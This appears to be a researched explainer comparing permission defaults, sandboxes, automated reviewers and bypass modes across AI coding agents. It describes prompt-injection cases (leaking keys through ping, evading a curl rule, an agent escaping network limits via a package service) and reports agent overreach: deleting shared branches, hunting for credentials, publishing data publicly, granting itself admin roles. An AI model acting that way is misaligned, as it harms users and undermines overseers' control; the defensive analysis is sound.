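# Permission and human-approval defaults in AI agent products

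## What is a permission default, and what can it control?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Other agents browse the web, send email or buy things. Most of these actions are harmless, but a few destroy work or give away secrets, so every product needs a rule about what the agent may do without approval. The permission default is the rule that applies unless the user changes the settings.

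Permission defaults can change substantially. Claude Code used to prompt the user for approval before running a command or modifying a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that, from August 14, 2026, new sessions on most plans start in a mode where a second model evaluates the agent's actions.

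### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how an agent works. The program around the model, called the harness, combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer to the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the output to the text and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

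According to Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, "the model never runs anything". It sends a request to the harness, and permission controls apply before the harness acts. The harness can carry out the request, refuse it, or hold it until a person or another model decides. The model receives any refusal as it would any other result, and can then try another approach.

Anything a tool returns, including web pages and files written by strangers, becomes part of the text the model reads next. The harness checks a command before it starts, but a single command can set off thousands of operations that never pass through the loop.

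### Sandbox and approval policy

Agent products combine two controls, which teaching slides from UT Austin summarize as "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" The first is a sandbox, which the operating system or a container enforces and which limits the files and network addresses an agent's commands can reach. The second is an approval policy, which specifies who must agree before an action runs.

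The sandbox continues to restrict a command after it starts. In Codex, package managers and test runners inherit the limits of the command that launched them, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Claude Code's optional sandbox also restricts every process that a command starts, according to Anthropic. Neither sandbox covers everything the agent does. Claude Code's own file and web tools follow permission rules instead. Codex's sandbox doesn't cover tools that users add through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside services, and Bolin notes that these tools must enforce their own safeguards.

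An agent might need to run `npm install` to add a library to a JavaScript project. The command downloads the library from a public registry into the project folder, and may then run a script that came with it. If that script is malicious, it could search for passwords and send them to its author.

| | Approval prompts on | Approval prompts off |
|---|---|---|
| **Sandbox on** | The install stops at the closed network boundary, and a person decides whether to let it through. | The install fails if the network is closed. If the user opened the registry's address beforehand, it runs silently, and the script can write only to permitted folders and contact only permitted addresses. |
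| **Sandbox off** | A person sees the command and decides. After a yes, the script can do whatever the user's account can do. | The install runs at once, and the script can do whatever the user's account can do. |

The top-left cell doesn't show how much each approval allows. In Claude Code, a person who approves a new network address opens that address, and the command stays inside the sandbox. But the agent may also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and approving that request removes both the file and network limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* likewise lists blocked network requests and escalations out of the sandbox as separate actions that need approval.

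With the sandbox off, the person has only a line of text to judge, and it looks the same whether the library is safe or malicious. Fixed rules have the same weakness. The programming site Arrange Act Assert describes a rule that stops Claude's file-reading tool from opening `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. An install script can still print that file unless the sandbox blocks the read.

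A sandbox's protection also depends on its settings. By default, Claude Code's sandbox leaves login keys in the user's home folder readable, according to the developer guide *Claude Code Sandboxing*. In the top-right cell, therefore, only the list of permitted addresses stops the keys from being sent out. A registry can also give an agent a way around network limits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, analyses a case in which OpenAI's agents, in internal tests with some safeguards disabled, did this through a shared package service that could make outside requests on their behalf.

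### Four possible deciders

When an action reaches the approval policy, the decision falls to a fixed rule, a person, an automated reviewer or nobody.

A fixed rule compares the request with a written list. Claude Code's rules can deny an action, ask the user about it or allow it, and Anthropic documents that the program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. A rule that denies all commands beginning with `aws` therefore blocks even a harmless one that another rule allows. Users can add to the list as they work. Choosing "don't ask again" for a test command saves an allow rule, which lets similar commands run without a prompt. Rules are fast and predictable, and persuasive wording doesn't affect them. But because they match text, they can miss the same action written differently. For example, a rule meant to restrict the download tool `curl` to GitHub addresses doesn't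 match the same download when an option comes before the address.

A list can also be wrong. Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data out but let `ping`, a tool for testing connections, run without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that `ping` performs.

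A person can know things that no rule contains, such as whether a folder matters. An approval prompt sends the request to a person and stops the agent until someone answers. The same paper treats people as a weak link in security because they may misread a prompt or set a policy too loosely. In an unattended run, such as an automated build at night, nobody can answer, so the product has to settle the question some other way. Claude Code has a mode that refuses any action that would otherwise trigger a prompt. Codex can run without prompts inside its sandbox, doing only what the sandbox allows.

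An automated reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in the person's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which reviews only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision.

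It is disputed whether a model should have this role. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a model reviewer has no precise specification, so nobody can prove that it will apply the intended policy, and that an attacker can look for inputs that fool it. This is a fair objection to relying on a model reviewer alone, but a weaker reason to prefer a person, whose decisions have no precise specification either.

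In bypass mode, nobody decides whether the agent may take an action. The mode removes permission prompts and, in some products, the sandbox as well. Anthropic advises using Claude Code's bypass mode only in a container or virtual machine where the agent cannot cause damage.

One policy can use several deciders. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

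### Overreach, prompt injection and plain error

Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, with no attacker involved. Anthropic gives examples adapted from its internal incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. In another, an agent hit a login error and began to search the machine for other credentials instead of asking. Anthropic finds this behaviour hard to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving carried too far.

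In plain error, the agent misjudges the facts, for example by mistaking a shared database for a test copy or somebody else's branch for its own. Prompt injection involves an attacker, who uses text in a web page, file or message to try to make the agent follow someone other than its user.

The controls do not work equally well against injection, overreach and plain error. Network limits weaken many injection attacks because stolen data has to be sent somewhere, but they do much less against overreach. A sandbox that lets an agent push code to a company server cannot distinguish a push the user wanted from one the user would have refused, because that requires knowing what the user asked for. Plain error is hard to catch even for an attentive person, who may share the agent's mistaken belief that a database is a test copy. In that case, blocking the agent's access to the real database protects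 it better than asking the person for approval.

Anthropic also lists a fourth cause, a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, but wrote in the same post that it did not see this in practice. The motive makes little difference for a permission control, since blocking the action works in every case.

### Why an instruction is not a boundary

Users often include a safeguard in their request, such as "ask before deleting anything". This may well change what the agent does, but the harness still permits the same actions. Anthropic says explicitly that in Claude Code, instructions in a prompt, or in the project file where users keep standing instructions, shape what the model tries to do, while the program enforces the permission rules.

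An instruction can fail because it reaches the model as text in the same stream as everything else, including whatever an attacker planted in a web page. Developers can mark which parts of the stream are trustworthy and train models to respect the marks, but according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, persistent attackers have consistently found ways past such separation. The model may also break an instruction without an attacker, for example by deciding that a file is temporary and that removing it does not really count as deleting it. In long sessions, when the conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may omit or alter an early request.

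Anthropic's automated reviewer also reads the user's messages, so it can block a deletion if the user told the agent to "ask before deleting." This protection still depends on a model interpreting the instruction. A deny rule or a read-only folder does not depend on interpretation, although someone has to set it up correctly.

### Why the default matters more than the available settings

Users can adjust nearly everything described so far, and a careful user could set up a strict policy. Research on older permission systems suggests that many people would not do so, and that asking them for approval more often is a poor remedy.

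Android phones once showed a list of permissions before each app installation, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. In late 2011, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory (*Android Permissions*, 2012). In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that the permissions existed. However, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions.

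Some browser warnings did better. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown during normal browsing in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious software and fake login sites. For warnings about a site's security certificate, the figure was 33% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. This gap had several possible causes, two of which were defaults. Firefox remembered users' exceptions, while Chrome asked again on every visit, which may have made users pay less attention. Chrome also made a fifth of its certificate warnings impossible to bypass, compared with 1% in Firefox, so its rate left out some of the warnings users were most likely to heed.

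The same study contains a small test of a default in the strict sense. Firefox's dialog for making an exception had a pre-ticked box that made the exception permanent. Users unticked it 21.3% of the time and kept the preset choice the other 78.7%. Some users who left it ticked presumably wanted a permanent exception, so the result does not measure inattention.

People quickly pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) reports a brain-imaging experiment in which activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their own devices. Compliance with the permission warnings fell substantially over that time, but more slowly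 when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

Coding agents' prompts differ from all of these because they concern work the user has just requested. If anything, they resemble the certificate warnings more than the malware ones. Nearly every malware warning in the 2013 study was genuine, but many certificate warnings came from harmless sites that were badly configured, and a request to run a test suite is usually harmless too. Requiring approval for everything therefore uses up users' attention on routine commands, leaving less for the rare one that matters. Akhawe and Felt also found signs that technically skilled people ignored warnings more often, though they inferred skill from the use of pre-release browser versions and Linux.

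## What do Claude Code and Codex do without asking?

Claude Code and Codex both let an agent edit project files without asking. By default, Claude Code sends most commands to an automated reviewer and leaves its optional sandbox off. Codex runs commands in a sandbox with no network access and asks a person when the agent needs to act outside those limits. Codex also offers an automated reviewer as an option.

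### How Claude Code moved from prompts to a reviewer

Until August 2026, Claude Code started in a mode that asked before most edits and commands. In March 2026, Anthropic described two existing ways to avoid these prompts. Users could turn on the sandbox, which was safe but needed new configuration for each added capability, or start the program with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which let the agent act freely without prompts. That month Anthropic introduced auto mode as a third option, at first as a preview that users had to switch on.

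Auto mode then became the default in stages. On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. It cited tests in which the reviewer stopped more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic at first kept the old default for Enterprise customers and for developers who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, so that administrators could review the change. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November, version 2.1.283 made auto mode the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan and provider. People who had already chosen another mode keep it, but Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch.

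The old behaviour is still available as Manual mode. Claude Code has six modes, and users can switch between most of them during a session by pressing Shift+Tab.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working directory, and commands that only read | A person decides |
| acceptEdits | The same, plus edits and common file commands such as `mv` and `rm` in the working directory | A person decides |
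| plan | Reading and research; edits wait until the user approves a plan | The reviewer judges commands if auto mode is available, and otherwise a person does |
| auto | Reading files, and edits in the working directory | The reviewer decides |
| dontAsk | Whatever runs in Manual mode, plus anything an allow rule covers | Claude Code refuses |
| bypassPermissions | Nearly everything | A few actions still bring a prompt or a refusal |

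### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, each tool call goes through a fixed series of checks, and the first check that applies settles the matter.

Auto mode applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules first, but it ignores the broadest allow rules, such as one that permits every shell command or every Python script, because an agent could use them to run anything without review. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still apply. Allow rules also cannot approve changes to what Anthropic calls protected paths, which include the `.git` folder, the files a shell runs when it starts, and Claude Code's own configuration. These changes go to the reviewer because an agent could use them to make a command run later or to loosen its own restrictions.

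If no rule applies, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the working directory, with an exception for protected paths. It prompts the user the first time the agent uses a file tool to read outside the working directory. The user can allow all such reads from then on or block them in every later session.

Everything else, mostly shell commands and network requests, goes to the reviewer. One exception is an `rm` command aimed at a location such as the home folder or the root of the disk. In the terminal, Claude Code shows a prompt for this command and refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. The check can miss commands, and it covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, so a different program could delete the same folder.

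When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, usually just the name of the rule the action broke, and can look for another way to do the task. If the reviewer gives no verdict, for example because its reply is unreadable, the action doesn't run.

### What the reviewer sees

When Claude Code itself sends a review request, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple reads and searches. Anthropic removes the results of all tool calls, so text on a malicious web page can't reach the reviewer directly, though it can still mislead the agent whose actions the reviewer judges. A separate check on Anthropic's servers scans incoming results for suspicious text before the agent reads them.

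Removing the results leaves gaps in the information the reviewer receives. If the agent runs a script already in the project, for example, the reviewer sees the command but not the script's contents. Anthropic has filled some of these gaps by giving the reviewer specific facts. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes, Claude Code checks for any and reports the result to the reviewer. According to Anthropic's August announcement, the reviewer is also told whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted, since a push that is routine in one repository can be a leak in another.

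As of late November 2026, the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5 by default, whatever model the agent used. Newer versions of Claude Code can instead have Anthropic's server review actions as part of the agent's ordinary requests.

An agent can also start a second agent, called a subagent, to do part of its work. The reviewer checks the task description before the subagent starts, then each of its actions, and finally its report. A report that fails the last check still reaches the main agent, but with a security warning at the top.

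### What the reviewer blocks and allows

The reviewer trusts the working directory and the remote repositories connected to it when the session began. It treats everything else as external until someone lists it as trusted. Anthropic publishes long lists of what the reviewer allows and blocks by default, and whether a command is allowed often depends on one of its details.

| Allowed by default | Blocked by default |
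|---|---|
| Pushing commits to the project's repository, including its main branch | Force-pushing, which can overwrite other people's commits |
| Installing libraries that the project already lists | Downloading a script and running it immediately |
| Reading `.env` and sending a password to the service it belongs to | Printing a working password into the conversation or a file |
| Deleting the exact jobs the agent started in this session | Deleting a database or similar resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name |
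| Web requests that only read | Sending sensitive data to an outside address |

Other blocks protect human oversight. The agent may not approve its own pull request (a proposal to merge code), switch off automated checks, or disable a test that guards a security feature. It may not start another agent that runs without approvals or a sandbox. It also may not send keystrokes to the terminal window running Claude Code, since it could use them to change its own permissions.

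Anthropic gives three examples from inside the company. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its software). It had also queued deletions that would have cut off training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked all three. None involved an attacker, and the third would have been hard to catch with a fixed rule, because the role was wrong only in relation to what the user had asked for.

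In auto mode, Claude Code can normally push to a project's main branch without a person seeing the command first, even though the push can affect everyone who works on the project. Anthropic suggests an ask rule for teams that want a person to approve these pushes. Auto mode also normally allows library installs, and with the sandbox off, nothing confines a malicious install script.

Users can change the reviewer's decisions through their messages. A restriction such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it in a later message. Permission has to be more specific, so "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. Some blocks, such as the one on sending code or secrets to an outside party, stay in place whatever the user writes. To send them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

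If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it pauses and Claude Code asks the user about the next action. Auto mode resumes once the user approves one. Users cannot change either limit. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually happen because the reviewer lacks information about the organization's systems, which an administrator can supply by listing trusted repositories and services.

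### Sessions that do not start in auto mode

Unattended runs are the main exception. Since version 2.1.302, a run started with `claude -p`, the command for scripts, begins in Manual mode unless someone chooses another. Claude Code then refuses any action that needs approval, unless an allow rule or the developer's own approval program allows it. According to Anthropic, some of these runs could start in auto mode before that version, for example when they used a third-party cloud provider. If a developer chooses auto mode for an unattended run, the agent keeps working even after it reaches the limit of 3 or 20 blocks, but the blocked action fails.

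Claude Code also starts in Manual mode for organizations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, though their users can still switch to auto or bypass mode. Sessions with older models that auto mode doesn't support fall back to Manual mode.

A project's own settings files can select acceptEdits, but they cannot turn on auto mode or bypass mode. This matters because those files often come with code somebody else wrote, which should not determine how closely the user supervises the agent.

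The documented rules seem to leave a gap. When a project file specifies auto mode, Claude Code ignores that setting, but it then uses the built-in default instead of the preference in the user's personal settings file. On a recent version, the built-in default is auto mode, so a user who had chosen Manual mode could end up in auto mode after opening such a project in the terminal. Starting the session with an explicit mode avoids this, because the command-line flag overrides every settings file.

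### What Codex allows inside its sandbox

By default, Codex uses the `workspace-write` setting, which lets it edit files and run commands in the workspace (the current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`). Commands have no network access. The default approval policy, `on-request`, makes Codex ask before it edits a file elsewhere or runs a command that needs the internet. OpenAI documented these defaults in June 2026, and *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, still listed them in early September.

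In a folder without version control, which records earlier states of a project, Codex instead recommends starting in read-only mode, where edits and commands need approval. It may also start read-only in any folder until the user marks the folder as trusted. Treating folders without version control differently makes sense because the sandbox lets the agent change files in the workspace without review, so the user depends on being able to restore an earlier version. However, version control can't restore changes that the user never committed, and the sandbox permits commands that overwrite them.

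In Codex, the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders inside the workspace stay read-only. The last two hold instructions and settings for agents. Git can run scripts stored in `.git`, so an agent that could write there could plant code that later runs outside the sandbox. In Codex the operating system blocks these writes, whereas Claude Code protects many of the same places by sending changes to its reviewer. Committing also writes to `.git`, so a Codex agent has to leave the sandbox to commit.

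Web search works despite the closed network because it doesn't go through the agent's commands. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains and returns stored copies of pages. An attacker who changes a website therefore can't immediately feed instructions to the agent through search, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. Users can switch to live results or turn search off.

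Codex applies a different rule to outside services, where it always asks before taking an action that the connected tool's developer has labelled destructive. This protection depends on developers labelling their tools' actions honestly and completely.

Users can adjust Codex's approval policy separately from its sandbox. According to OpenAI, Codex asks about any command outside a small trusted set under `untrusted`, and under `never` it doesn't ask at all but the sandbox stays in place. Users can also write rules that let commands starting with particular words run outside the sandbox, require a prompt for them or forbid them. OpenAI recommends these rules over opening the sandbox more broadly. The default limits cover writing and network access, so keeping the agent from reading a file of passwords requires a separate restriction.

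### How the operating system enforces the sandbox

A program can open a file or a network connection only through a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox attaches limits to a program when the program starts, and the kernel blocks any request that breaks them. Programs that the first one starts inherit the same limits, so a sandbox can restrain an install script that nobody has read.

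On a Mac, Codex starts each command with Apple's `sandbox-exec` and a profile for Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. On Linux, it combines Bubblewrap and seccomp. Bubblewrap gives the command its own view of the disk, in which some folders are writable and others are read-only or absent. Seccomp filters system calls and can refuse those that open network connections.

*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that in November 2025 Codex relied on Landlock, a kernel feature for restricting file access, on Linux. OpenAI switched from Landlock to Bubblewrap in version 0.115, which ended support for the first version of Microsoft's Linux layer for Windows.

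In September 2025, Codex still had no sandbox on Windows, according to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or give the agent full access. InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) explains that OpenAI later built its own sandbox because Windows' built-in isolation methods did not fully meet the needs of a coding agent. By November 2026, Codex enforced file and network limits on all three operating systems, according to Bolin's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (2026).

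Claude Code's optional sandbox has a narrower reach. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* confirms that in early December 2026 it was still off by default and did not work on Windows without Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 (WSL 2). When turned on, it lets commands write only to the working directory, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. Commands can reach the network only through a proxy that checks each address against a list of allowed addresses, which starts empty. In auto mode, the agent states which addresses a command needs, and the reviewer can allow them for that command only. Sandboxed commands still inherit any passwords stored in Claude Code's environment variables unless the user changes that setting.

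When Codex runs inside a Docker container, the host may block the Linux features that its sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI advises users to rely on the container for isolation and run Codex with full access inside it. A malicious project can then access anything else in the container, including the user's Codex login.

The cloud version of Codex runs in a container that OpenAI manages, not on the user's computer. During setup, the container can use the network to install libraries and can read any secrets the user has configured. Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent then runs offline unless the user has enabled internet access. If the agent follows an injected instruction while working, it can't read those secrets or, by default, send data over the internet.

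### Auto-review as an option in Codex

Users are still interrupted by permission prompts when an agent needs to act outside the sandbox. In April 2026, OpenAI argued that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission to contact google.com. Its solution was Auto-review, which sends those requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

Auto-review changes only who decides, not what the sandbox allows. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the main actions it is meant to stop:

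- sending private data or credentials to untrusted destinations
- searching for passwords or login tokens
- weakening security broadly or permanently
- destroying things in ways that are hard to undo

The reviewer grades each request by risk. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs sufficient authorization from the user, and the policy prohibits critical-risk actions. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. Requests to control an app on the user's screen still go to the user.

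Auto-review was still off by default in early September 2026. Users of the ChatGPT desktop app, which by then included Codex, first had to enable it in the general settings. OpenAI notes that enabling it only adds the mode to a menu and doesn't select it or change existing chats. OpenAI turns auto-review on for its own staff, and Anthropic similarly uses auto mode internally.

Codex's Auto-review has far fewer actions to judge than Claude Code's reviewer, which examines most shell commands, including those that affect only the project. When Claude Code's sandbox is off, nothing else stops a command that the reviewer wrongly approves. A wrong approval in Codex also lets an action past the sandbox boundary, but anything the agent did not ask to run outside the sandbox stays confined.

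### The same tasks under each default

| Task | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the project | Runs | Runs |
| Edit a file outside the project | The reviewer decides | A person decides |
| Run the project's tests | The reviewer decides, unless an allow rule covers the command | Runs in the sandbox, without network access |
| Install a library the project already lists | The reviewer normally allows it | A person decides, because it needs the network |
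| Commit changes and push them to the project's repository | The reviewer normally allows it | A person decides |
| Force-push to that repository | The reviewer blocks it, unless the user has specifically approved it | A person decides |

Codex asks before every push, whether ordinary or forced, because both need the network. Most of these requests will be harmless, which makes people likely to stop reading them. Claude Code interrupts much less, but it relies on a model to tell ordinary pushes from force-pushes. Codex can, however, let a test suite run without judging its contents, because the sandbox limits what a bad test could do, while Claude Code has to decide from the command alone whether to allow it.

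### What the bypass modes remove

The two products' bypass modes have similarly alarming names but remove different protections. In Codex, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, also available as `--yolo`, turns off both the prompts and the sandbox. According to OpenAI, it also switches web search to live pages, so the agent is more exposed to hostile text when it has the fewest limits. Someone who only wants to avoid prompts can use the `never` policy and keep the sandbox.

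Claude Code's bypass mode removes the prompts, the reviewer and the special treatment of protected paths. Deny rules still block actions, and ask rules still trigger prompts. Claude Code also still prompts when it recognizes an attempt to delete the home folder or another critical location, although version 2.1.311 added a setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, that turns off that prompt too. A sandbox that the user has turned on stays on, but by default the agent can retry a failed command outside it, and in bypass mode that retry needs no approval. A strict setting prevents retries outside the sandbox.

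The user has to enable bypass mode when starting Claude Code and, the first time, accept responsibility in a warning. On Mac and Linux, Claude Code refuses to start in this mode with administrator rights unless it detects that it is running in a sandbox. Once bypass mode is available in a terminal session, an agent in plan mode still has instructions to plan without editing, but Claude Code doesn't block the edit if the agent tries to make one.

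### What administrators can lock

Organizations can override individual users' choices in both products. In Claude Code, administrators can use managed settings to fix the starting mode and turn off auto mode or bypass mode. If they turn off auto mode during a session, the session leaves it as soon as the new setting arrives. Organizations can also add actions that the reviewer must never approve, even at a user's request.

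Codex administrators use a separate requirements file. OpenAI uses one to restrict which sandbox modes and kinds of web search its employees can choose, and its configuration requires them to log in through the company's workspace. According to OpenAI, administrators can decide whether Auto-review is available and replace part of its policy with their own, which overrides anything a user writes. They can also set network rules, but those rules don't open a connection that the sandbox keeps closed.

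## What do other American coding tools allow by default?

Most other American coding tools that run on a programmer's own computer still ask the user before running a command that could change something. The main exception is Cursor, whose recommended default has combined a sandbox with an automated reviewer since May 2026. Tools that run on a remote machine, such as Cursor's Cloud Agents and Kiro Web, normally don't ask, and the user checks the finished work instead.

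| Tool on the user's computer | Edits in the project | Shell commands | Network access | MCP tools | What the bypass mode removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in VS Code (November 2026) | Not specified for ordinary files | Common read-only commands run; others ask | Web fetches ask | Ask | Prompts; a sandbox stays on if the user enabled it |
| Cursor (October 2026) | Outside the reviewer's scope | Run in a sandbox, or go to the reviewer | Sandboxed commands reach a built-in list of sites | The reviewer decides | The reviewer and the sandbox |
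| Gemini CLI (undated documentation) | Ask | Ask | Commands that use it ask | Not listed in the default policies | Prompts |
| Kiro (November 2026) | Ask in the terminal; depend on the chat's mode in the editor | A few read-only commands run; others ask | Web fetches ask | Ask | Prompts; deny rules stay |
| Grok Build (July 2026) | Ask | Ask | Open to any command that runs | Ask | Prompts; deny rules stay |

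### Prompts with a list of safe commands

In November 2026, new GitHub Copilot sessions in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, started with "Manual permissions" unless an organization had set another default, according to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Common read-only commands run without approval, while `rm` and other risky commands need it. When the agent joins several commands, VS Code checks each one, so a deletion still needs approval if it follows a harmless command.

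Microsoft describes this automatic approval in VS Code as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". The program that splits up commands can misread the syntax of some shells, and the rules may not catch a disguised command. A user's rule against a command triggers a prompt rather than blocking the command. Copilot can also approve a command before checking that rule if it classifies the command as read-only or the command runs in a sandbox.

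Approvals in Copilot sessions are fairly narrow. Approving a website doesn't cover its subdomains, and permission to read a file doesn't include permission to edit it. For an MCP tool, VS Code shows the tool's name and inputs, but a user can also choose to trust every tool from one server. An older type of session, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027, prompts the user before contacting a website and again before adding the page's text to the conversation. The second prompt is meant to guard against prompt injection, which works through text the agent reads.

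Copilot users can also switch to "Assisted permissions", where a model reviews each tool call and the user decides on any it doesn't approve. VS Code's sandbox is a separate option, in preview on Mac and Linux and experimental on Windows.

Copilot's terminal version asks for approval before each potentially destructive action, according to GitHub's *Allowing tools*. The user can allow the tool once or for the rest of the session, and some prompts also let the user save the approval for that folder. GitHub's *Configure Copilot CLI* lists `touch`, `chmod`, `node` and `sed` as examples of commands that may need approval. `touch` only creates an empty file or updates a file's date, while `node` can run any JavaScript program, so prompts of very different importance can look similar.

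Google's Gemini CLI, another terminal agent, reads files without asking but requests approval before it writes a file or runs a shell command, according to Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*. In an unattended run, it refuses any action that would normally need approval. If a user denies a tool completely, Gemini CLI removes it from the list of tools the model receives. Its sandbox is optional, according to Gemini CLI's *Core concepts*.

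Gemini CLI resolves conflicts between rules by rank. An administrator's rule outranks a user's, which outranks one in the project's files, and Google's built-in rules come last. A user's allow rule can therefore override a project's deny rule, whereas in Claude Code a deny rule always beats an allow rule.

Fewer people now encounter these defaults. Gemini CLI stopped serving Google's consumer accounts on June 18, 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reports that business customers and people with paid API keys kept access. Google still updates the program, which had reached version 0.63.0 by October 8, according to wal.sh's *CLI Coding Agents* (2026).

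xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes Grok Build. In July 2026, xAI's *Permissions* listed Ask as the default mode, which prompts for anything the user hasn't already allowed. Even after a user chooses "always allow", Grok Build prompts for dangerous commands such as `rm` and `git push` unless the user writes an explicit rule for them in the settings. An optional Auto mode uses a model to approve safe actions.

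According to xAI, the sandbox is off by default and the network is open. The sandbox profile for normal development restricts where commands can write, but lets them read the whole disk and use the network. Two stricter profiles are meant to block network access for commands, but the block works only on Linux. Someone who chooses the `strict` profile for an untrusted project on a Mac therefore gets the file restrictions but not the network block.

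Until recently, Grok Build's users may also have approved commands without seeing them in full. Version 1.0.0, released on August 7, 2026, made prompts display the complete script, according to eWeek's *Grok Build 1.0 Adds Full Command Previews as AI Agent Workflows Scale* (2026). The same article reports that in July a researcher found version 0.2.93 uploading complete code repositories to cloud storage. Better prompts would not solve this problem, because they cover actions that the agent requests, and the program itself was sending the data. The company has since stopped these uploads.

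### Cursor's sandbox and reviewer

Cursor is a code editor built around an AI agent. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, Auto-review became the recommended default in version 3.6 on May 29, 2026. A week earlier, Cursor stopped offering new users the "Ask Every Time" mode, although they can reproduce it with an empty list of approved actions.

Auto-review handles each action in this order:

1. An action on the user's list of approved actions runs immediately.
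2. A shell command that can work within the sandbox's limits runs there without a prompt.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including MCP tools, web fetches and commands that need wider access.

If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can retry it outside the sandbox, and the reviewer judges the retry. Auto-review doesn't apply to ordinary edits in the project. Cursor has separate protections that can require approval before the agent deletes files, changes files outside the project or uses a browser.

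Cursor's sandbox is more open than Codex's. By default, commands can reach a long list of package registries and developer sites, so `npm install` works without a prompt. An install script can write only to permitted places, but by default it can read most of the disk. The permitted sites include github.com and all addresses under googleapis.com, where Google offers file storage to the public. A malicious script could therefore read an unprotected key in the home folder and upload it to an attacker's account on a permitted site. Since version 3.23, released on October 1, 2026, users can limit reading to the project and the system files that common tools need.

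The reviewer is a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Anthropic's Haiku as a fallback. Before it decides, it can read files on the user's computer, including a script that the command would run. It therefore has better information than Claude Code's reviewer, but an attacker can also use text in a file to try to influence its decision.

After a block, the agent can look for another approach. If it still considers the action right, Cursor shows the user an approval prompt. The user makes the final decision, but only on the blocks that the agent chooses to dispute.

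Users can tell the reviewer in plain English what to block, for example every command that changes a Kubernetes cluster. The reviewer tends to follow these instructions but may not, so they are weaker than a deny rule. A project can also include its own instructions and sandbox settings. Cursor combines the project's instructions with the user's, but the project's sandbox settings take priority over the user's. A cloned repository could apparently include looser settings, although these can't override a team's policies or Cursor's built-in protections. Grok Build avoids part of this problem by ignoring a project's choice of permission mode.

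### Antigravity's choice at setup

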